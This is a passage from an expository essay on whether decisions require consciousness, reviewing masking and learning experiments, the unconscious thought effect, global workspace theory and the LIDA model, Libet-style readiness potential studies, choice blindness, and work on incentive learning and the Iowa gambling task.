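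Pessiglione and colleagues expected awareness to help in such a task. They thought people would learn the right responses within a trial or two if the symbols were visible. They excluded two further participants who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large sums.

*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* describes a similar result with masked arrows, in which people took the risk more often after the arrow that predicted a gain. The effect disappeared when a shape flashed on the other side of the screen and drew attention away from the arrow. So learning in this experiment needed attention to the cue, even though the cue was hidden from awareness.

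Later attempts mostly failed. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered attempt to repeat the 2008 experiment with its original design. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists that attempt as a failure under the entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, and quotes its finding of "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

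People might still learn something about hidden symbols that does not show in their choices. The heart normally slows more after bad feedback than after good, if the feedback is informative about performance. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, recorded heartbeats during a version of the task and asked about the symbol after every trial. People's hearts slowed more after losses than after wins when they had seen the symbol, but responded the same way to both when they had not.

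In Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, the question was whether people could use hidden symbols whose value they had already learned consciously. The 38 participants pressed a key to approach a symbol or did nothing to avoid it. One symbol always rewarded approach and the other always rewarded avoidance. The researchers measured learning with

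d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here, hits are the proportion of winning symbols that a person approaches, false alarms are the proportion of losing symbols she approaches, and z converts each proportion to a standard scale. Someone who can't tell the symbols apart scores 0, while approaching 93% of the winning symbols and 7% of the losing ones gives a score of about 3.

The average was 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. The data from the masked symbols were about 17 times more probable if there was no learning than if there was learning of the size the researchers expected. When the researchers then masked the symbols that people had just learned to recognise, the average fell from 2.90 to −0.26, which was not reliably different from 0. Without information to guide them, people tended to repeat whichever choice had just won, which seems to be a simple way of choosing.

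After every masked trial, participants said whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. Skora and colleagues excluded every trial on which someone was correct and had any confidence, even a hunch. The remaining trials could still have revealed unconscious knowledge that works as it does in blindsight, by improving what feel like pure guesses, but they showed no sign of it. Someone who thinks that unconscious knowledge produces hunches could object that the exclusion removed the trials on which it worked.

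One might expect habits to be different. People often say that habits run without awareness, and a habit does not require anyone to work out what an action will lead to. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people for 400 trials to take or pass four symbols, each of which led to one of two ice creams. By the end they were right about 98% of the time. The researchers then announced which ice cream was now worth points, so that two of the symbols required the opposite response from the one people had practised. The results for the 75 people they analysed were:

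| Symbol in the test | Correct response | Correct when visible | Correct when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still valuable | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Newly valuable | Take | 54% | 44% |
| Still worthless | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| Newly worthless | Pass | 67% | 56% |

With visible symbols, people did much better when the old habit gave the right answer, so the training had evidently produced habits. With masked symbols, their performance was the same whether the habit was right or wrong. They did slightly better on symbols they should pass, probably because they passed more often when unsure. The masked symbols triggered neither the habit nor a decision based on the new values.

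The failures are more convincing than the original result, because the later studies checked awareness on each trial and included tests that could support the absence of an effect. Many of them come from overlapping teams, though Skora and colleagues also cite a failure by Reber and colleagues in 2018. *The value of consciousness* treats the question as settled for humans and suggests that this kind of learning needs awareness because rewards have to be felt. The experiments don't support that explanation, because they hid the symbol but let participants see and enjoy every reward they won.

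### Thinking about a purchase while doing something else

People may also weigh information unconsciously even when they are aware of all of it. Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) claimed in *On Making the Right Choice* that people make simple choices, such as between towels, better after conscious thought, but make complex choices, such as between houses or cars, better after unconscious thought.

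In their first experiment, people read about four cars. Some learned 4 facts about each car and others learned 12. They then either thought about the cars for four minutes or did a distracting task for the same time. With 4 facts per car, those who had thought about the cars chose the best one more often. With 12, about 60% of the distracted people chose the best car. About a quarter of those who had deliberated did, which is the rate expected from guessing. But each group had only about 20 people.

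The usual explanation is that people can consciously consider only a little information at a time. *Not Merely Experiential* describes a typical experiment of this kind, in which people read 48 facts about four apartments, one at a time and in random order. According to the theory, unconscious processes sort these facts and combine them into an overall judgement while people attend to something else.

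Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested this by combining 61 earlier experiments and running their own. They found a small advantage for distraction in the combined results, but the studies that reported it were mostly small, and a striking result in a small study can easily be due to chance. In their own experiment, they tested 399 people under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable and found no advantage. They concluded that the claim had no reliable support. The same year, Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, found no benefit in the decisions of experienced or trainee clinicians.

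Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, asked 822 people to evaluate apartments and still found the effect in two of three experiments. They also asked participants what they had been thinking about before giving their evaluations. In those two experiments, people who reported less deliberation about the apartments evaluated them better.

Even a reliable advantage would not show that people deliberate unconsciously. Some might form an impression while reading and keep it, while others think longer and change their minds for the worse. These experiments also usually score the option with the most good features as the best, but someone who cares more about fuel economy than cup holders has good reason to choose another car.

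### Arithmetic on invisible numbers

Working out a sum is a better model of deliberation because it takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. In 2012, Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues reported that people could do this without awareness. They used continuous flash suppression to hide sums such as 9 − 3 − 4, then showed a visible number for people to read aloud. People were slightly faster when the number was the answer to the hidden sum, but only for subtraction, not for addition.

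Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018. They found generally weak evidence for an effect after accounting for variation among the numbers people read aloud as well as among the people. A direct test did not support the claimed difference between subtraction and addition. Sklar and colleagues had excluded participants who seemed to be aware of the sums, so Shanks's objection about selection applied to their study. Moors and Hesselmann called the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive.

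In 2009 experiments by Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene, people added 2 to a digit or subtracted 2 from it, then said whether the result was larger or smaller than 5. For example, if the digit was 4 and the instruction was to add, the correct answer was "larger", because the result is 6. When the digits were masked, people could do either step alone better than chance, but not the two in sequence.

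Accuracy should drop when weak steps are combined. If each of two steps with two possible answers is right 60% of the time, and two mistakes cancel out, the sequence will be right only 52% of the time. So failure at the sequence is evidence that chaining needs awareness only if accuracy drops more than combining weak steps would explain.

People chained the steps imperfectly even when the digits were visible. They began the comparison before they had finished the arithmetic, and at first compared the original digit with 5. For the digit 4, this early comparison favours "smaller", which is the wrong answer.

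### Why would several steps need awareness?

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed *global workspace theory* in 1988, and it could explain this pattern. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and form coalitions that compete for attention. The winning coalition's information enters a "workspace", and the brain broadcasts it to processes throughout the nervous system. On this theory, people are aware of whatever is being broadcast.

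This would explain why single steps are easier than sequences. The process that recognises digits may have a direct connection to one that adds 2 and to another that compares numbers with 5. But few people have practised adding 2 and then comparing the result with 5, so the brain probably has no direct connection from the adding process to the comparing one. Broadcasting the result of the addition makes it available to all processes, including the comparison. Only one coalition can win at a time, so the steps have to happen one after the other.

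In *Neurocognitive free will*, Hills (2019) describes conscious control in similar terms, as effortful, limited to one thing at a time, and working within a small memory whose contents people can report. He thinks people use it to find alternatives when they deliberate. When people try to produce random sequences of numbers while remembering a changing series of letters, the sequences become more predictable. This suggests that coming up with varied options uses a limited resource. It doesn't show that the resource has to be conscious, because two programs sharing a small memory would also interfere with each other.

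The theory can also explain the learning experiments. To learn the value of a hidden symbol, the brain has to connect a shape, an action and a reward that comes a second or two later. But the failure of habits is more surprising, because researchers have generally assumed that well-practised responses can run without awareness, and 400 trials of training should have linked the symbol directly to the response.

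Another explanation is that masking weakens the signal. If the symbol barely registers in the brain, neither habit nor deliberation can use it, and the weak signal would also explain why people are unaware of it. Skora and colleagues reply that people can learn simple associations between sights and sounds under similar masking, so the brain does process hidden stimuli to some extent. This is some evidence against the weak-signal explanation, but a signal strong enough for a simple association might still be too weak for a choice. A cleaner experiment would compare conditions in which the signal is equally strong and only awareness differs.

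Brain recordings give workspace theory mixed support. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory. Supporters of both had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images for between half a second and a second and a half. Workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would represent what people saw and show a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The front of the brain carried some of this information but not all, and the second burst was mostly missing. One of integrated information theory's main predictions also failed.

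The experiment used clearly visible images and did not study decision-making. Its results count against a particular account of where and when broadcasting happens in the brain, but they don't settle whether deliberation needs some kind of broadcasting.

Chess engines calculate long sequences of moves without any global broadcast. A programmer specifies which result goes to which part of the code, so the engine doesn't need to make each result available everywhere. If workspace theory is right, people need awareness to chain unfamiliar steps because of how their brains are organised, which is no reason to think that every agent needs awareness to choose.

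### Does awareness do any of the deciding?

The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks that being conscious adds little to what a thought or decision can do. In his view, a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought that she is in it. If a chess player thinks that a square is unsafe, this gives her a reason not to move there. Her further thought that she is thinking this doesn't make the square any less safe. So the first thought could guide her move in much the same way if it were unconscious.

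Someone might object that people in the masking experiments could not use what they were unaware of. Rosenthal could reply that the mask removed a further thought about the symbol but also interfered with how the brain processed the symbol, and that this interference might be why people could not use it.

Part of this disagreement is about what "conscious" means. If a conscious state is one that the brain broadcasts, being conscious affects what the state can do. If it is one that the person has a further thought about, being conscious may make little difference. Rosenthal can accept that deliberation requires broadcasting and still deny that it requires consciousness.

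Peter Carruthers, also a philosopher, accepts something like the global workspace but argues that decisions never enter it. He thinks only sensory material can, such as sights, feelings, mental images and the sound of words in one's head. Suppose a woman is wondering how to get to a meeting and says to herself, "I'll take the train." She is conscious of the words, but they don't settle what she will do on their own. She has to understand them as a commitment, and they lead her to the station only because she also wants, unconsciously, to keep it. So if a decision is whatever settles what she will do, the sentence is not her decision.

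One could reply that the sentence is part of the decision, since without it she might not have gone. People call a signature on a contract a decision, even though it takes effect only because others read it and act on it. Either way, Carruthers's view concerns selection. The woman may still need conscious words and images to compare the train with the bus, so his view leaves an important role for awareness in deliberation. But it makes it risky to assume that people select an action when they consciously tell themselves they will do it.

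### A program with a global workspace

Programmers can build a workspace into software. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) describes LIDA, a model of the mind that Stan Franklin and his colleagues based on Baars's theory. Its predecessor, IDA, was designed to find new postings for US Navy sailors.

LIDA works in cycles, and Franklin estimates that it would complete five to ten per second. In each cycle, it builds a model of its current situation from what it senses and remembers. Many small programs called *attention codelets* search this model, each for a particular kind of information. Codelets that find related information form coalitions, and LIDA broadcasts the contents of the strongest coalition to the whole system. It then selects an action in response.

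In a familiar situation, one LIDA cycle may be enough. Wallach and colleagues say that the system then selects its response unconsciously, even though a conscious broadcast triggers it. This account is close to Carruthers's. It also fits the ice cream experiment better than the idea that habits run without awareness, because even a habitual response in LIDA follows a broadcast.

In an unfamiliar situation, LIDA deliberates over several cycles. Suppose it controlled the delivery robot, and the proposal to take the bridge won the first broadcast. This might activate a stored rule against taking fragile parcels over bumpy roads, which could win the next broadcast as an objection. Further cycles might bring up a memory that the road was recently resurfaced, or a proposal to use the tunnel. Proposals and objections grow weaker with each cycle, so a strong proposal outlasts a weak objection. Deliberation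 ends when a proposal meets no objection or when time runs out. If the same solution keeps working, it becomes a habit that needs only one cycle.

Unlike the tree search in the earlier example, this procedure does not need a complete list of actions and scores before it starts. Anything in the system's memory can become relevant if it wins the competition. This is much closer to how the traveller remembered her sister halfway through planning a flight. It is less clear whether the procedure would work as well in a complicated environment, because nobody had fully implemented LIDA when Wallach and colleagues described it.

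LIDA shows that broadcasting can be programmed. Wallach and colleagues call the broadcast contents "at least functionally conscious", but accept that the model might not capture experience. If experience is nothing more than this kind of broadcasting, a finished LIDA would have it, and so would not be an unconscious chooser. Someone who thinks experience involves something more can accept that LIDA would compare proposals, respond to objections and settle on an action, but still doubt that it would feel anything.

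## Does a decision come before awareness of it?

Masking experiments hide information that people might use in deciding. Other experiments test when people become aware of their decisions, or whether they can say afterwards why they made them. If the woman at the chessboard chose the knight move before she was aware of choosing it, her awareness seems to have come too late to cause the choice. And if she then gives the wrong reason for the move, she may know less about how she chose than she thinks.

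### Libet's clock

Before people make a movement at a time of their own choosing, electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow negative drift in voltage called the *readiness potential*. It can begin a second or more ahead of the movement. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet wondered whether people are already aware of wanting to move when the potential begins. On the traditional view of free will, as Libet (1999) describes it, conscious will should appear before the potential or as it begins, and command the brain to act.

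Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested this with a clock in which a spot of light circled a screen every 2.56 seconds. A student watched the spot, waited for one full turn, and then flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it, without planning when. Electrodes on her forearm registered when the muscle became active. A few seconds later, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers averaged the brain recordings from 40 movements at a time because they could not measure the potential reliably in a single recording.

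These are the averages for the five students whose data they used:

| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Potential begins, when the student reported planning some of the movements | About 1,000 ms |
| Potential begins, when she reported no planning | About 550 ms |
| She is aware of wanting to move | About 200 ms |
| She is aware of actually moving | About 85 ms |

So even without planning, the potential usually began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move. In 5 of the 37 series of movements it began later, about 270 milliseconds before the movement by one measure, so it preceded the reported wish by much less.

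Many people have drawn a large conclusion from these intervals:

1. The readiness potential begins before people are aware of intending to move.
2. When the potential begins, the brain has already decided to move.
3. So the brain decides before people are aware of deciding.
4. Nothing can cause what happened before it.
5. So awareness of deciding does not cause the decision.
6. Other decisions work in the same way.

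### Can people time their own intentions?

The first step depends on the students' reports. To check them, Libet and colleagues gave the students weak pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asked them to time the sensation in the same way. The students placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for this moves the wish to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which slightly widens the gap between the start of the brain activity and the wish.

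But the errors varied a lot. One student placed the pulses 217 milliseconds too early on average in one session, and another student placed them 157 milliseconds too late in a different session. The average time of the wish ranged from 54 to 422 milliseconds before the movement. The students also reported moving before any muscle activity began, which Libet and colleagues thought might reflect awareness of the brain's outgoing command. Still, the potential nearly always began before the wish, even after each session was corrected for its own error.

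Researchers can't check the reported time of a wish against a known time, as they can with a pulse. Libet's theory of sensation adds to the problem. *Decoding time from space* (2026), a review of the clock method, explains that he thought people experience a touch about half a second after its detection but refer the experience back to the moment of the touch. If he was right, an experience can seem to occur earlier than it does. But this doesn't support the view that awareness comes before the decision, because if people also refer their intentions back in time, they become aware of them even later than they report.

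*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported brain activity so long before the reported decision that timing errors of a few hundred milliseconds would not matter. Participants lay in a scanner watching letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right hand, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They nearly always placed the decision within a second of pressing. The researchers trained a program to predict from patterns of brain activity which button a person would press.

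Two brain regions, one at the very front and the other further back in the parietal cortex, carried information about the choice seven seconds before people said they had made it. The scanner measures blood flow, which responds slowly, so the activity itself may have begun up to ten seconds before they reported the choice.

The predictions were poor, however. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the graphs for these two regions go no higher than 60%. The brain might already have decided, with the scanner recording the decision badly. Or the person might have had only a slight leaning towards one hand, which later events often reversed. Similarly, someone who knows only a voter's age can predict her vote a little better than chance before she casts it.

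Soon and colleagues' results don't settle which of these is right. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, says in a press release from idw that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made" and that researchers still need to investigate whether people can reverse a decision prepared in this way. In a control experiment in the same study, participants consciously chose a hand at a moment set by the researchers, and activity in the region at the front of the brain again predicted which one. It is therefore risky to call the early activity unconscious from its location alone.

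### Has the brain decided when the potential begins?

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, challenged the second step of the argument. They proposed that activity in the brain's movement areas rises and falls at random, and that a person moves when it happens to reach a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the activity x changes by

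(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

I is a constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The leak k pulls the activity back down, more strongly the higher the activity is. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c sets the size of the fluctuations.

Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, the activity would rise to 0.2, where the leak cancels the push, and stay there, so the person would never move. With noise, the activity wanders around 0.2 until a run of upward fluctuations takes it to 0.3.

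This would explain the readiness potential because researchers calculate it by averaging recordings from the seconds before each movement, aligned to when the movement began. If someone filmed the sea and kept only the ten seconds before each wave that wet a certain step, the clips would on average show the water rising towards the step, even though nothing special happened when the rise began. At other times the water rose just as far and then fell back without reaching the step, but those clips are not in the average.

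Libet and colleagues had considered a model of this type. They objected that something in the brain must still change when the potential begins, so the model would only divide the brain's initiation of the movement into an early stage and a final one. Schurger's account of the averaging answers this objection, because selecting recordings that ended in a movement can make the average rise gradually even if no trigger started the rise.

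Schurger and colleagues also predicted that, if brain activity is always fluctuating, people told to respond to a sudden interruption should respond faster when their activity already happens to be high. In a second experiment, fast responses did follow a slow negative drift that began well before the interruption. People could not have been preparing for an interruption they could not predict, so such a drift need not mean that someone has decided to move.

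On this model, the decision occurs when the activity crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts this at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is very close to when people report wanting to move. The clock is not accurate enough to show which comes first.

Noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people wait for a target to appear on a screen or skip ahead whenever they liked. Brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before people chose to skip than before they skipped on instruction. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise also decreased before the decision. This suggests that some consistent preparation precedes a freely timed movement, though people can prepare to move without having decided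 to.

The model also does not show that awareness starts the movement. If a random fluctuation determines when someone moves, her awareness of wanting to move does not, even if the two occur together. This is unsurprising in this task, because the students were only picking a moment to move.

### Do choices for reasons begin in the same way?

Libet and colleagues limited their conclusion to spontaneous acts and said their evidence did not rule out conscious initiation when people deliberate first. The last step of the argument drops this limit. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) cites a definition on which four features help to make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous or innovative, nothing outside the agent immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Flexing a wrist for no reason at a random moment is a good example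 of a spontaneous action with no immediate external trigger, but a poor example of one that serves a goal or responds to reasons.

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices made for reasons. Eighteen people saw pairs of charities and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, the key they pressed determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 regardless of the key. In both conditions, participants saw the same kind of display, made the same movements, and responded as soon as they had decided.

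| | Arbitrary | For a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 0.99 s | 2.33 s |
| Consistency with the person's own earlier ratings (chance is 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| People whose voltage fell reliably in the last second | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but did not detect one before the donations that depended on the choice. The difference in voltage remained when they compared only each person's faster donation choices (1.63 seconds on average) with that person's slower arbitrary ones (1.40 seconds), so speed did not seem to explain it. A separate signal that reflects preparation to move a particular hand was the same in both conditions, so people apparently prepared the movement itself in much the same way.

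The evidence that the potential was entirely absent is weaker than the evidence for a difference. In the main analysis, the results for the donations were inconclusive. After the researchers changed the baseline period, the data were about three times more probable if there was no potential than if there was one, which counts as moderate support for its absence.

Maoz and colleagues adapted Schurger's model to explain the difference. Two accumulators, one for each key, race to a threshold of 0.3. In an easy donation choice, the push is 0.23 towards the preferred charity and 0.06 towards the other, and the noise level (c) is fairly low, at 0.08. With their leak of 0.52 and no noise, the first accumulator would reach the threshold in about 2.2 seconds and the second would never get beyond 0.12. In an easy arbitrary choice, the pushes are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and c is 0.22, so noise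 largely determines which key wins and when. On this account, people's values drive the donation choice in another brain region, and the fluctuations that produce the readiness potential no longer determine when people move.

The experiments on wrist movements therefore don't show that people decide unconsciously which charity to support. The missing readiness potential doesn't show that they decide consciously either, because Maoz and colleagues did not ask people to time their awareness of deciding, and the accumulators that compare the charities could run with or without awareness. A decision made for a reason might begin unconsciously and leave no trace in this signal.

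Newer experiments also suggest that the readiness potential is a poor guide to what people are aware of. In one method, researchers interrupt people at unpredictable moments and ask whether they were preparing to move, so participants do not have to read a clock. Using this method, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) concluded in *Probing for intentions* that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing a movement.

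*Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* (2026) recorded people playing a sliding-block game in which they were aware of some of their moves but not others. A negative voltage began about 600 milliseconds before both kinds of move, and its size did not differ significantly between them. It occurred further back on the head than the usual readiness potential, so it may be a different signal. An earlier positive voltage was larger for moves that people made without awareness. If these results hold up, brain activity differs early on between actions people notice and actions they don't, but the difference is not in the build-up that Libet's argument relies on.

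### Do people know why they chose?

People could become aware of a decision promptly and still be wrong about their reasons for it. In some of the studies Mudrik and colleagues reviewed, people explained a decision without mentioning the factor that experimenters had changed to influence it.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. It describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Almost four times as many preferred the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered.

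Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people explain a choice, they often rely on common beliefs about why people choose things instead of observing their own minds. In another study they discussed, participants read about a woman applying for a job. Some learned details such as that she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. When asked how these details had affected their opinions of her, participants gave almost the same answers as outsiders who were only guessing. Both groups were right about what affected judgements of her intelligence, but most of their answers were wrong, so having made the judgements themselves apparently gave participants no advantage.

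Ben Newell and David Shanks, who criticised much of the research on hidden cues, offer a different explanation of the stockings. The shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and compared each with the best so far. If the last pair seemed a little softer, a shopper took it for that reason. Position then affected her choice only through the order in which she examined the pairs. Her answer, "It was softer", correctly describes her comparison and leaves out only why the last pair seemed softer. This objection seems fair. The stockings were also identical, so shoppers could only describe a slight impression or make something up.

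In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On some trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the switch immediately on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% when later claims of suspicion were counted. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he had chosen a woman partly because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

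The effect has appeared in more important decisions and in comparisons that seem easier. Hall and colleagues had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped in the rejected one for them to try. The shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the switches. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the same researchers secretly altered voters' answers to a political survey. The voters detected 22% of the changes, and many defended positions opposite to the ones they had marked a few minutes earlier.

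Some people may have noticed the switch and been too polite to say so, although the researchers gave them several chances to mention it afterwards. But politeness does not easily explain why the false feedback can also change later choices. In a follow-up with faces, people who had accepted a switch were more likely to prefer the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again.

Another criticism is that people may be able to learn more about their choices than they usually try to. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. It is still unclear how accurate their descriptions were, because to notice the wrong photograph they only had to remember which face they had chosen.

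Choice blindness is weaker evidence about choosing than it first appears, because the participants explained their choices after making them, usually while looking at the wrong face. A participant could have consciously preferred one face for its smile, forgotten this within seconds, and then invented a reason to fit the photograph in hand. That participant would still have known the real reason when choosing. A similar problem arises when a language model explains an answer it has already given.

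### What would late or mistaken awareness show?

If better experiments confirm that awareness of deciding always comes slightly after the decision, such awareness would never start a decision, but it could still affect what happens next. Libet and colleagues thought that people could use the last 150 to 200 milliseconds to veto a movement consciously, and the students they tested reported urges to move that they had stopped. The 1983 experiment doesn't show whether unconscious activity starts the veto too.

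A conscious intention that follows the start of the readiness potential could result from earlier brain activity and also cause the later activity that moves the hand. In a row of dominoes, the second falls because of the first and also knocks over the third. Haggard and Libet wrote that such an intention must be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause, but Libet's timings show only that it did not cause the activity that came before it.

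Awareness can also matter long before the decision. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that Libet's students had consciously decided to move when they agreed to take part, and that only their awareness of the exact timing was late. Similarly, the woman at the chessboard may consciously picture her opponent's replies, reject two squares because of what she pictured, and notice that she has settled on the third square a moment after doing so. This late awareness would refute the claim that people need awareness to perform the final step, but not the claim that they need it to compare options.

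A shopper who is wrong about why she took the stockings on the right can't reliably tell us how she decided, but, as with the snack bars, she still knew what she was taking. Unreliable reports also make it harder to combine these experiments into a single case against conscious choice. Libet's timing of the wish to move is itself a report about deciding, so doubting such reports weakens the evidence about when awareness occurred.

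## Does valuing an option require feeling?

The shoppers who took the stockings on the right couldn't explain their choice, but they presumably liked that pair slightly better than the others. This suggests another argument that choosing requires consciousness. To compare options, a system has to give them values, and an outcome gets its value from how it feels or how the system expects it to feel. A system without feelings therefore has no values to compare. It might do whatever has the highest number attached, but it would not prefer anything. The argument would also supply an explanation that McCarthy's account of choice lacks, of what it is to prefer one situation to another.

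Not every option gets its value from how it makes the chooser feel. A man who buys life insurance for his children's sake won't be alive to feel anything when the policy pays out. The thought of their being safe may make him feel better now, but only because he already wants them to be safe, so this feeling can't be what gave their safety its value.

The argument is more plausible for basic values, such as the value of food, drink and avoiding injury, from which people might build their other values. Several psychologists and neuroscientists think that animals acquire or use these basic values through feeling.

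### Rats that have to taste the food again

Steven Byrnes's blog post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who studied how an animal's bodily needs affect what it works for. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though the lever had given them a drink. Other rats, which had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty in sessions with no lever or chain, pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain in the same test.

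So the rats apparently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. It also happens when a food becomes less attractive. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry slow down when full only after they have eaten the food in that state. Balleine and Dickinson reported a similar result in 1991. Their rats became ill right after drinking a sugar solution, which normally puts a rat off the taste, but they worked less for the solution only if they had tasted it again since the illness.

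*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes other experiments in which animals that have eaten their fill of a food stop working for it at once. This need not conflict with Dickinson and Balleine's results. An animal that eats its fill tastes the food while becoming full, so it gets the experience that the other rats lacked.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The illness had already changed how his body would react to watermelon, but he kept seeking it until he felt the reaction.

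Dickinson and Balleine think that experience links bodily states to goals. In their account, thirst makes sugar water taste better, and the better taste leads the animal to adopt it as a goal. *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure* (2008) cites them to support the idea that pleasure connects sensation with goal-directed action. If Dickinson and Balleine are right, a rat without feelings might have reflexes and habits, but its bodily needs could not give it goals.

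But the experiments show only that the rat needs contact with the food, not that the contact has to feel like anything. Byrnes explains the results by dividing the brain into two systems. One, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits that respond to food and drink according to the body's needs. The other learns from experience to predict how good things will be. In the thirsty rats, the learning system has learned that the lever leads to sugar water, but not how good sugar water is for a thirsty rat. The innate circuits would respond strongly to the drink, but they get no signal that it is coming. The learning system learns the drink's value once the rat drinks it while thirsty. This explanation would work equally well whether or not the rat enjoyed the drink.

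Rats can also sometimes come to value a food differently without tasting it again. In an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats learned that when a small stick came out of the wall, disgustingly salty water would be sprayed into their mouths. One rat stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely short of salt. Almost at once, before tasting any more salt water, the rats went up to the stick and gnawed it. The stick had only ever signalled something disgusting, so its new value can't have come from past enjoyment. A defender of the argument could still say that the rats felt a craving for salt at the time.

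Timing may explain why these rats didn't need to taste the spray again. The stick appeared only eight seconds before the spray, whereas a rat that presses a lever has to walk to the food and open a flap. In a 1992 study by Balleine, rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they didn't go and open the flap.

### Gut feelings in a card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gives feelings a somewhat different role. He noticed that some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, kept their intelligence but made disastrous decisions about money, family and friends. They also had weak emotional reactions. He proposed that when healthy people consider an option, they have bodily reactions, called *somatic markers*, that reflect how similar situations turned out before. Negative markers warn against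 the option, and positive ones encourage it. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain can also reproduce its own part of the reaction without involving the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997), players took cards from four decks in a game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Each card from deck A or B won $100 in play money, and each card from C or D won $50. Some cards also carried a loss, and these losses totaled $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B and $250 for every ten from C or D. A player therefore had a net loss of $250 on every ten cards from A or B and a net gain of $250 on every ten from C or D. The game ended after 100 cards, but players were not told this beforehand.

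After 20 cards, and then after every 10, the researchers asked players to tell them everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They also measured tiny changes in sweating, known as skin conductance responses. They divided the game into four stages:

| Stage | Average start | What players could say about the decks |
|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | First card | Nothing yet |
| Pre-hunch | About card 10 | They had lost money but did not know which decks were better |
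| Hunch | About card 50 | They suspected that A and B were riskier |
| Conceptual | About card 80 | They could explain why |

Bechara and colleagues reported that, during the pre-hunch stage, healthy players began to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck and began to prefer the good decks. Patients with ventromedial damage did not show this increase in sweating and chose badly. Some worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

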